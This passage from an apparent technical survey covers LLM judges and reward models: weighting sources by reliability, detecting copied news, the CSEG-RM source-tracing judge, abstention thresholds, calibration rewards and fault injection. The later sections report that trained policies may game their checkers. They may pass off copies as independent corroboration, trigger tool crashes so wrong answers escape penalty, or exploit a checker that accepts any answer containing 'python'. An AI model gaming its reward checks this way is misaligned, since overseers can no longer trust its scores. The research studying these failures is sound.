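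Since reliability varies by subject, a developer can answer some of these objections by setting weights by topic. Schlichtkrull's background checks can include evidence that a source is untrustworthy on one subject, such as healthcare or news about a particular advertiser. The difficulty is that splitting a record by topic leaves fewer checked claims for each estimate. Suppose a site is right 90% of the time overall but has got only three of six mathematicians' birth dates right. Six checks are too few to justify a reliability of 50%. The developer could treat the overall record as equivalent to ten earlier checks, nine of them correct, and combine the two:

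(9 + 3) / (10 + 6) = 0.75

If the site is equally accurate in both directions, its support for Shannon's date then has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9, and raises the date's probability from 0.60 to 0.82 instead of to 0.93. As more checks on mathematicians accumulate, the site's record on that topic gradually counts for more than its overall record. For specialised topics, though, Hwang and colleagues found that there may be too few other sources to compare with.

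The judge can also adjust a source's weight for the particular claim. A local newspaper that reproduces Shannon's birth certificate deserves more weight as evidence of his birth date than its general record suggests, and a famous encyclopaedia deserves less if its entry confuses two people. The text of a page can help the judge make these adjustments. In Yao and colleagues' tests, adding page text usually made models worse at ranking long lists of sites by authority, but when two sites had similar PageRank scores, it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at picking the higher-scoring one from 51.9% to 84.2%.

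To learn such adjustments, a judge needs training examples in which the highly rated page is wrong and the poorly rated one is right. Without them, a judge can earn full reward by following the ratings alone. Pan and colleagues' fake news test has no such examples. Developers can test for this problem by swapping two sources' track records and checking how the verdict changes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists choosing which source to trust in a conflict as an open research question, and recommends separating a source's authority from how persuasively it is written.

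## Checking whether several sources are independent

Reliability weights can still mislead a judge when its sources share a mistake. A judge that finds a page giving Claude Shannon's birth year as 1918 can search again, but a second search helps only if it could find the right year when the first found a wrong one. If both searches return the same page, or two pages that took the year from one obituary, the results will agree whether or not the year is right.

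Two searches can fail for the same reason. If a search service has not indexed the good page, no query to that service will find it. A judge that looked up the wrong person named Shannon will repeat the mistake if it reuses its query. Even if the judge finds two good pages, it may misread both in the same way, because the same model reads them.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured how far repeated readings of the same document share errors. A small language model read a memo about an invented company up to 32 times and estimated the company's revenue each time. If each reading had made separate errors, averaging 32 readings should have reduced the variance of the error by 65%, but it fell by only 18%. A rule that treated the 32 readings as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true revenue only 26% of the time, compared with 94% after one reading. When 16 reports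 came from 16 separate memos, the same rule's intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

A tool can also share the judge's weaknesses. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials with twelve models and found that the models accepted a wrong answer more readily when it was a mistake they tended to make themselves. A search tool that summarises pages with the same model as the judge is therefore a poor check, because it may repeat the judge's typical mistakes and the judge is especially likely to believe them.

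### Retrieve, trace, merge and weigh

A judge can cross-check a claim in four steps:

1. Retrieve evidence more than once, changing the query, the search service or the type of source.
2. Trace each report to the place its information came from.
3. Merge the reports that share an origin.
4. Weigh the agreement and conflict among the origins that remain.

Suppose the judge finds five pages about Shannon. Three newspapers give his birth year as 1918, while an encyclopaedia and a university website give 1916. If the judge counts pages, 1918 leads by three to two. But all three newspapers credit the same news agency obituary, so they count as one source. The encyclopaedia cites a birth record and the university cites an interview with a relative, so 1916 has two independent sources and 1918 has one.

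When the judge searches again, its query should leave out the date in the answer, because including it would favour pages that contain that date. Varied sources also help a model find an answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave small models questions about invented events, with up to five documents all supporting the right answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document brought no significant improvement, but documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, improved correctness by 17 to 47%. None of the documents was false, so the experiment does not show that variety helps a model catch errors.

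To trace a report to its source, the judge can look for a credit such as "according to AP", or for quotations and mistakes that appear in several reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) also suggests checking who owns each outlet and when it published its report. If language models wrote the reports, the judge should check which models were used. The system in *Grading the Narrators* (2026) does not count two reports as corroborating each other if they share a model family or an upstream source.

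Merging doesn't have to mean discarding everything but one report, because a second article based on the same interview may include something that the first left out. In *Split the Labor* (2026), Wu groups sources that share an origin and discounts each group according to its size. The discount makes a group of m reports count as

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three exact copies have a ρ of 1 and count as one report. With a ρ of 0.5, three reports count as 1.5. Bara showed that the formula is exact in a simplified model where all the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. In the memo experiment, ρ was about 0.81, so 32 readings of one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports.

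After merging pages that share an origin, the judge can combine the remaining evidence using likelihood ratios and reliability weights. If separate origins conflict, it should check whether they describe the same thing and, if they do, look for another origin. If only one origin remains, the judge has a single source, regardless of how many pages it has read.

### The limits of comparing texts

Two pages can have similar wording even if neither copied the other. For example, two people who separately looked up Shannon's birth record might both write "Shannon was born on April 30, 1916". Bara proved that no rule can always tell copies from independent reports by their content alone. Suppose two sources, each right 70% of the time, support a claim that was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If one copied the other, the claim has a 0.70 probability of being true. If they are independent,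 the probability is 0.845. A rule that uses only the reports' content must assign the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

Bara also tested software that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. Rewording the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but increasing the number of separate sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara chose the wording to be misleading, so the software might do better on ordinary reports. Long identical passages are stronger evidence of copying, because two reporters rarely write the same paragraph independently.

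### How judges respond to copied news

Metales and colleagues used such passages to estimate how much news is copied. Among 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019, their software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 shared a source, mostly because the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or licensed the same article. The other 27 matched only on standard text such as login notices. When the software ignored such text, 97% of the links in the sample were correct and the overall share stayed at 18.9%.

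They then tested whether four language models treated copies as extra confirmation. Each model judged single claims about invented people, using no tools and seeing only short reports that stated the claim. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each judge accepted. The "one-source note" stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The "source table" listed each report's outlet and original source, with no guidance on what to conclude.

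| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with one-source note | Three copies with source table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims far more often when given three copies of a report than when given one, although the copies added no information. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash's could only have been small because it already accepted most claims from a single report. All four judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since the reports were almost their only evidence.

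The one-source note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. It lowered Gemini Flash's acceptance to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten. Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims after reading the note, but it also rejected the true ones. It seems to have taken the note as a warning about the claim instead of counting the copies as one source, because without the note it had accepted 64% of false claims after a single report. A mistaken one-source note could make such a judge reject correct answers. A false note saying that the copies were independent is less dangerous, because it did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance.

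The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating one user's table swayed all their models, including a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. Their models had to choose between two conflicting values, whereas the judges here could reject a claim. A judge's response to repetition may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

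### Removing copies before the judge reads them

Since notes did not work on every judge, Metales and colleagues also tried changing the evidence. Their software grouped linked articles into chains and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this in a simulated news stream where each copied lie appeared once and then in ten reprints. Showing only the earliest reports lowered the four judges' acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and their acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points.

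The judges still believed many copied lies, partly because the software missed some reprints. It recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Each missed copy looked like another source. Removing copies helped Gemini Flash least because it already believed a single report.

Rewriting defeated the software completely. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles in their own words, and the software linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations:

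novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report

The test treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. For example, a report with 20 such items, four of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 was told to invent a few extra details, the share caught fell to 74%.

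The test did much worse on articles that journalists had based on a shared source, catching only 17% of them. A reporter who rewrites a press release usually adds names and figures, so the article looks new even if the claim at issue still comes from the press release.

Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. The table shows the share of lies that two of the judges accepted.

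| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for copies overstates performance because the same software had originally found those chains, but the result for rewrites does not have this problem. Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

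Removing copies did not help against collusion, in which two outlets agree on a lie and each writes its own report. Neither report copies the other, so the software has nothing to merge. To catch collusion, a judge would need evidence from outside the articles, such as a link between the outlets.

Counting chains can't replace the judge either. In the simulated stream, a rule that accepted any claim found in two chains accepted 57% of the copied lies and rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source. A judge should use independence as one piece of evidence, since several independent sources can still be wrong, and a good source can be right without corroboration.

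### CSEG-RM, a reward model trained to trace sources

Metales and colleagues changed what the judges read but did not train them. CSEG-RM, a judge by Zhao and colleagues, is the closest example of a reward model trained to recognise independent sources. It scores an answer by the first of six checks that the answer fails. CSEG stands for "cross-source evidence grounding", where grounding means how well the documents an answer draws on support it. The checks form a decision tree that branches after the fourth, depending on whether the documents agree.

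| Check | What the answer must do | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite a relevant document for its main claims | 1 |
| 2. Number of sources | Rely on at least two sources | 2 |
| 3. Independence | Cite sources with at least two separate origins | 3 |
| 4. Conflict | Recognise any conflict among the retrieved documents | 4 |
| 5. If the documents agree | Report their shared claim without exaggerating or weakening it | 5 |
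| 5. If the documents conflict | State which source supports which position | 5 |
| 6. Only if the documents conflict | Prefer the better evidence, or admit that it cannot decide | 6 |

An answer that passes every check on its path scores 7. If an answer cites three newspapers for Shannon's birth year, but all three reprint the same obituary, it passes the first two checks and fails the third, so it scores 3.

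For the third check, CSEG-RM is instructed to trace each cited source to its "evidence root", the origin of its support for the claim. Articles that reprint or paraphrase one press release share a root, while two reporters who interviewed different witnesses to one event have separate roots. The model must list the roots it finds and the documents under each, so a developer can inspect its reasoning.

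If the check counted websites instead of evidence roots, nearly every answer would pass. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant and found that 85 cited several pages that all traced back to one root. All 256 had already passed a correctness check, so a reward based only on correctness would have given those 85 full credit.

### Constructed examples and balanced verdicts

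Zhao and colleagues created training examples for the later checks by rewriting answers and adding documents to the retrieved ones. They designed each rewritten answer to fail at a chosen check or pass them all, so they knew the correct verdicts.

The added documents were shorter than the real ones and had neater dates and cleaner text. A simple rule based on those features found 90.5% of them with no false alarms, so a judge could have learned to recognise added documents instead of tracing evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore matched each added document to the style of the real ones and placed it at a random position. They also added the same number of documents to every example, using irrelevant ones on related topics where necessary. After these changes, the rule no longer flagged any document.

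They split each example into one training item per check and balanced the items used for GRPO so that every verdict at every check appeared 488 times. The conflict check has three possible verdicts and the other six checks have two each, making 15 verdicts and 7,320 items. Without balancing, a judge can do well by always giving the most common verdict. They did not balance the items for supervised fine-tuning this way. After fine-tuning alone, the larger model passed nearly every answer on the check for attributing a conflict to its sources.

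Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to train CSEG-RM: fine-tuning on correct judgments by Qwen3-32B, GRPO with a reward for each correct verdict, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The table shows the share of exactly correct scores on CSEG-Bench, a set of 1,160 constructed examples that frontier models and human experts had checked.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
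|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.3% | 54.7% | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 56.5% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The combined method worked best for both models, perhaps because fine-tuning provides reasons for the verdicts while GRPO rewards only the verdicts. Doubling the model's size made little difference. On the independence check, the trained 4B model had an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

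The advantage of constructed examples over ordinary answers was 20.2 percentage points for the 8B model, compared with 12.6 points for the 4B model. But Zhao and colleagues constructed the test examples in the same way as the training data, which may have favoured the models trained on constructed examples.

### What the policy learned

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with the 4B version of CSEG-RM to write answers from fixed sets of documents. A separate judge gave its answers an average score of 2.83 before training and 4.19 afterwards. Much of that rise came from basic citation, but the pass rate on the independence check also rose, from 57% to 65% of the answers that reached it. This comparison is rough, because many more answers reached the check after training.

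The policy may have learned to choose sources with separate origins, or to describe copies so that they looked independent. Since the documents were fixed, an honest answer could not cite more separate origins than they contained. Zhao and colleagues describe an "honest ceiling" test of whether the policy had learned to pass off copies as corroboration, but report no result. Using a separate judge gives some reassurance, though the same wording could have misled both judges.

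CSEG-RM judges only the documents it is given. It cannot look up the news agency story behind three newspaper articles or search for a page that contradicts them, so it has to infer the articles' origins from clues in the text. A tool-augmented judge would need to check the independence of pages it had found itself, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. Their data were also mainly Chinese and came from one search service.

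The score also measures whether sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If two independent sources wrongly gave Shannon's birth year as 1918 and no retrieved document disagreed, an answer that cited them and repeated the year could score 7. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using CSEG-RM alongside a separate check that the answer is correct.

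## Abstaining or lowering confidence when a tool fails

A judge that traces its sources may find that only one is left, or none if the search service is down. It can then retry the call, use another tool, judge from its own knowledge with lower confidence, or abstain, which means explicitly refusing to give a verdict.

When a tool call fails, the judge can retry if the fault is temporary or use another tool if it is lasting. It can also rely on its own knowledge if it was nearly certain before the call. Otherwise it should abstain, unless the answer under review caused the failure, in which case the failure alone may justify a verdict.

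### When a verdict is worth the risk

Suppose a correct verdict earns the judge 1, a wrong one costs it c, and abstaining earns 0. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − c(1 − p). This is above 0 only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, the judge should decide only when its confidence exceeds 0.75. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit Chow's threshold, after Chow's 1970 paper on when a classifier should reject an input.

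For example, the answer about Claude Shannon's birth date starts with a 0.60 probability of being correct. If the search service is down, passing the answer has an expected reward of 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60, so the judge should abstain. If the 90%-accurate search tool works, the judge should give a verdict whatever the result, because it will be either 93% sure the date is correct or 86% sure it is wrong.

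A judge that follows this tool scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.60 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. If the service has an even chance of having recovered, a retry adds 0.30 to the expected score, and the judge should make the call unless the penalty for making it is larger than that. Each further failure makes a recovery less likely and reduces the expected gain from the next retry.

For a judge that chooses between pass and fail, abstaining makes sense only if c is greater than 1, because the more likely verdict always has a probability of at least 0.5 and c = 1 sets the threshold at 0.5. *TIAR* (2026), a study of models that answer questions, points out that a reward scheme of +1, −1 and 0 fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are.

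Developers can also reward the model for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the size of this reward to control how often a model abstains. If the reward for abstaining is a, the threshold becomes (a + c) / (1 + c). With c = 3 and a = 0.9, the threshold is 0.975, so the judge should abstain even when a page has raised its confidence about Shannon to 0.93. Under this scheme, a judge that always decides and is right 85% of the time gets an average reward of 0.40 per item, less than half the 0.9 it would get by abstaining on everything.

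### Confidence with search and with code

The threshold works only if the judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on question-answering agents, not judges. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one given a tool and instructions for using it, and one trained with the tool through reinforcement learning. The table shows the average confidence each version stated on questions that all three got wrong.

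| Test | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a code tool gives visible signs of trouble, such as syntax errors, while a search returns something for almost any query, so the agent treats finding a page as finding the answer. They did not test this explanation separately, and the two tools also handled different kinds of question. If the pattern holds for judges, a judge that uses search will abstain too rarely when the pages it finds are poor. Even with code, the average confidence in wrong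 answers was at least 0.868, so abstaining below 0.75 would probably have stopped few of them.

### Training stated confidence with proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a reward that a model maximises on average by stating its true probability of being right. The best-known example, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (q − Y)², where q is the judge's stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If a verdict has a 0.60 probability of being right, stating 0.60 gives an average penalty of 0.60 × 0.40² + 0.40 × 0.60² = 0.24, while stating 0.95 raises it to 0.36. Using the absolute difference between q and Y as the penalty would favour overconfidence, because the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.60 but 0.40 for claiming certainty.

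The Brier penalty can't be the whole reward. A judge that is 90% sure an answer should pass could write "fail" with a confidence of 0.10 and receive exactly the same average penalty. Developers therefore add a reward for the correct verdict:

R = Y − λ(q − Y)²

With λ = 1, a judge that states zero confidence receives a reward of 0 whether its verdict is correct or wrong. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, its stated confidence became much more accurate, but it answered only 22.3% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 43.1% under an ordinary reward for correct answers.

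Their own version keeps the two cases apart:

R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is correct

R = −β₂q² if the answer is wrong

Every correct answer now earns at least 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the best q is still the true probability. With this reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45.5%. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.303 instead of 0.528. This is a clear improvement, but a gap that large still makes a threshold of 0.75 unreliable.

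The agents were trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but on a live search service their confidence was still more accurate than that of ordinary search agents. The same reward also helped a model that solves mathematics problems with code. Xuan and colleagues did not make the tools fail, so it is unclear whether the trained agents would lower their confidence after an error message or a search that returned no results.

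### How a judge can end up always abstaining

Che and colleagues showed that a model can learn to abstain on everything even when abstaining earns no reward. Suppose the penalty for a wrong verdict is c = 3, and a judge starts out right 70% of the time and never abstains. Its average reward is 0.70 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.20 per item. Ideally, it would learn to abstain only when in doubt, but many of the same parameters affect its decisions on every item, so training can push it to abstain everywhere, including on items it would get right. Once it abstains nearly always, it rarely gives a verdict and so rarely earns the rewards that would reverse the change. The penalty for drifting from the reference model weakens in the same way. The average reward still rises from −0.20 towards 0, so training appears to be working.

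Che and colleagues experimented with models that answer trivia questions. On 500 questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could nearly always answer, the median probability that it would try to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. They had chosen the training mix so that answering every question would lose points, and this collapse in attempts disappeared when they removed the reward signal from the harder questions. A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Other teams have used a penalty of 1 without seeing a collapse.

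GRPO can also change the intended penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the judge abstains in seven of eight attempts and gives a verdict in the other, that verdict's advantage is −2.65 if it is wrong (reward −3) and +2.65 if it is right (reward +1). Because the two advantages are equal in size, training treats the penalty c as 1 instead of 3, which lowers the confidence threshold for giving a verdict from 0.75 to 0.5.

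Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and also report its confidence. The reward combines a Brier score with a larger reward for correct answers, and developers apply a confidence threshold only when they use the model. With this method, the 1.5B model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so the method may work less well when a judge writes out its confidence.

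Keeping the threshold out of training also lets developers change it later. The same judge could decide most items for a rough leaderboard and abstain more often when its verdicts serve as rewards.

### Teaching a model to notice missing evidence

A confidence score doesn't show developers why a judge is unsure. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained question-answering models to state whether the retrieved passages contain enough evidence. If so, the model quotes the evidence and answers. Otherwise, it warns that it is relying on its own knowledge and may still answer. Answering with this warning corresponds to judging with lower confidence.

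The training data contained equal numbers of questions with and without enough evidence. For the second group, the researchers replaced the supporting passages in the search results with distracting ones. A response in the required format earns 0.5 points, and correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient earns another 1. If that judgment is wrong, the score stays at 0.5. If it is right and the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more for an accurate quotation and answer.

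The table compares four versions of Qwen3-4B. TrustAlign trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. ARENA uses reinforcement learning with a reward that does not account for missing evidence. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly, then the share of unanswerable ones for which it reported that evidence was missing.

| Version | HotpotQA | QASPER |
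|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89.5% / 60.8% | 78.8% / 42.2% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% / 96.6% | 36.8% / 61.0% |
| ARENA | 90.5% / 38.7% | 73.5% / 20.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% / 66.2% | 74.3% / 74.9% |

TrustAlign made the model refuse too often, and ARENA made it refuse too rarely. GRACE struck the best balance, although its gain over the untrained model was modest on HotpotQA, a test of general knowledge. On QASPER, a test of questions about scientific papers, GRACE made the model report missing evidence far more often but slightly reduced its accuracy on answerable questions.

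Removing a passage imitates a search that misses the key page, so GRACE teaches a model to notice missing evidence but not to doubt a page that contains a false claim. A judge would also need examples in which it assesses the evidence for another model's answer.

### What to do with a missing verdict in GRPO

When a judge abstains while its scores are training a policy, the training software still has to handle the unscored answer. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and four are correct, but the judge's tool fails on two of the correct ones. The table shows the advantages GRPO would assign.

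| Treatment of the two unchecked answers | Two checked correct answers | Two unchecked correct answers | Four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the tool works | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Score them as 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave them out | +1.41 | No effect | −0.71 |
| Score them at the judge's confidence of 0.60 | +1.41 | +0.47 | −0.94 |

Scoring the two unchecked answers as 0 penalises them as heavily as the wrong answers, even though they are correct. If the software leaves them out, it calculates the average and standard deviation from the other six answers, and those two do not change the policy. Using the judge's confidence of 0.60 as their score comes closest to the result with a working tool. But it would reward unchecked wrong answers just as much if the judge had the same confidence in them, and the policy could learn to write answers that merely look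 right.

Leaving answers out can also eliminate the training signal from the rewards. If the tool had failed on all four wrong answers, the remaining four would have had equal rewards and advantages of zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the rewards cannot change the policy in such a group, although a penalty for drifting from the reference model still can. The software could repeat the failed checks later, or have the judge assess all eight answers without the tool so that they are all judged the same way.

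The code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives an answer a reward of 0 if the request to the judge fails, and counts an unreadable verdict as a fail. A related choice is whether to leave out answers that the policy ran out of space to finish. Gupta and Joshi report that doing so helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long.

*WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) treats inconclusive verdicts differently depending on their cause. Its grader tests a website written by a policy, clicking through it in a browser and giving a verdict on each function. During training, 17.8% of its 12,124 verdicts were at first inconclusive. Chen and colleagues attributed most of these to the website, for instance because a button did not exist, and counted them as failures. The rest, 3.1% of all verdicts, were inconclusive because of the grader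 and don't count towards the website's score.

They also recalculated the rewards with those last verdicts scored as 0. This changed how at least two websites compared in 19.2% of groups of eight, but changed which website or websites came top in only 3.0%. They did not retrain the policy with the altered rewards, so the effect on learning is unknown. Leaving a verdict out also involves an assumption. If all functions count equally, a website with four working functions and one inconclusive one scores 4/4, as if the fifth worked too.

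### Failures that cluster or that the policy can trigger

Leaving out unchecked answers introduces no bias if the tool fails at random, but it inflates measured accuracy if the tool fails more often on hard prompts. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and the tool fails on 50% of answers to hard prompts and 10% of answers to easy ones. Easy prompts then supply 64% of the checked answers. If the policy is right on 90% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, its measured accuracy is 72% instead of 65%. In training, the policy also gets less feedback on hard prompts, where it most needs to improve. Developers can correct for this by giving checked answers to hard prompts more weight, as long as the tool works on some of them.

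Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The judge did return verdicts in these cases, but hard problems probably also need longer programs and more obscure searches, which give tools more chances to fail.

Abstentions can also cluster on one kind of label. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) found this in *AutoRefine* when they improved the prompt of a judge that reviews code changes. They labeled each change by its later history, such as whether engineers merged or abandoned it. A second model, the teacher, saw the code and the label, and abstained when the code could not explain the label. The software then dropped that example.

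To test the teacher, Shahidi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random. In a set of 185 changes, the teacher dropped 13 of the 24 merged changes falsely labelled as abandoned and only 16 of the 73 that engineers had abandoned. The share of wrong labels fell from 24.9% to 20.4%. In a second set of 127 changes, where only hidden tests could reveal the faults, the share fell from 25.2% to 14.0%. But in that set the teacher dropped 20 of the 27 genuine failures along with 19 of the 21 false ones, and dropping every example labelled as a failure would have worked as well. Across both sets, the teacher kept 29 of the 33 failures falsely labelled as successes.

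Abstention therefore removed some noise but mostly missed the errors that looked like success. In a separate run without flipped labels, abstention left the judge with few failures to learn from. A high abstention rate is still a useful warning, which Shahidi and colleagues take to mean that the judge needs better inputs, such as the hidden tests, rather than a better prompt.

A policy can also learn to cause failures. If the training software leaves out answers the tool failed to check, a wrong answer that crashes the tool gets no negative advantage. GRPO does not reinforce such an answer directly, but it makes other wrong answers less likely, so those that crash the tool can make up a growing share of the policy's answers. For example, if a word counter breaks on apostrophes, a poem that is too short goes unpunished when it contains "don't". Scoring every crash as 0 would instead teach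 the policy to avoid apostrophes, so it is better to fix the counter. Until then, developers can track the abstention rate for different kinds of answer and send a random sample of unchecked answers to a slower, more reliable check.

### How wrong verdicts affect the policy

The penalty c should reflect how much a wrong verdict harms training. This depends on whether the errors are random or systematic, meaning tied to some feature of the answer.

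Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and randomly reversed some of the test results used as rewards. In the main experiment, each reversal applied to all 16 attempts at a prompt. When they reversed 20% of these groups, the model's average score was within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with correct rewards, although the uncertainty allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. With 30% reversed, it lost about 2 points, and with 40% reversed, its best score was 8.3 points lower.

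Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as p is below 0.5. Reversing single attempts is worse, because it can rank wrong answers above right ones within a group. At a rate of 10%, reversing single attempts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for whole groups. Tool failures often resemble reversed single attempts, because one call can crash while the next one works.

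A smaller experiment also found that a model can tolerate some random errors in its rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about one billion parameters on school mathematics. After 60 steps, it solved 51.7% of the problems with exact rewards and 51.6% with 10% of the rewards flipped. With 30% flipped, two runs reached 48.1% and 50.1%.

Real judges do not make purely random errors. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with Qwen3-4B, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's true score peaked at 70.4 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With a 30B judge, the policy reached 87.1. The researchers ran each setup once, and the two judges differed in the number and kind of errors they made.

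Gupta and Joshi concluded from their survey that the harm from a checker's error depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Wrongful rejections can also change a policy's behaviour. One policy learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

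Systematic errors that a policy can't exploit do less damage. In another experiment, the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when 100% was wrong.

In Gupta and Joshi's formula for random errors, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If a search service fails randomly on 10% of calls, and the judge marks every answer it cannot check as wrong, the signal shrinks to 90% of its strength, assuming the other verdicts are correct. A search tool that repeats whatever date is in the query is more dangerous, because the policy can gain reward with any date. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for agents' work but no studies of how those checkers' errors affect training, so applying these results to tool-augmented judges is an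 inference.

Wrongly passing an answer also seems to do more harm than wrongly failing one. In a code-generation study covered by the survey, the policy scored 20.8 with correct rewards, 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrongful approvals, although the formula gives both kinds of error the same signal strength. Developers can account for this by setting separate penalties. If the penalty is 4 for a wrong pass and 1.5 for a wrong fail, the judge should pass an answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.80, fail it below 0.40, and abstain in between.

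## Training on deliberately injected faults

Ordinary training data contains few tool failures, so developers can add them deliberately through fault injection. Software between the model and its tools replaces some good results with failed or false ones and records each replacement. The developer therefore knows which results were bad and can reward the model for handling them well.

Researchers have trained agents on injected tool faults, but a narrow search found no judge or reward model trained this way. The search was a single arXiv query, limited to papers since September 2025, and none of its six results was about a judge. CSEG-RM comes closest, but its developers altered the answers and documents it reads, not the results of its own tool calls.

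### Collecting failures and choosing where to inject them

Developers first need to know how tools fail in practice. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns. About 14% of these (24,510) were errors, which they sorted into eight families by form. A log like this supplies realistic error messages but will miss most silent failures.

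*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives five classes of tool fault from logs of conversations between users and agents. The last column gives an example of each for a judge.

| Class | What the tool returns | Example for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | No valid response | The search service is down |
| Incomplete response | Partial or malformed output | Word counts for five of seven stanzas |
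| Erroneous output | Wrong or inconsistent facts | A count of 342 for a 362-word poem |
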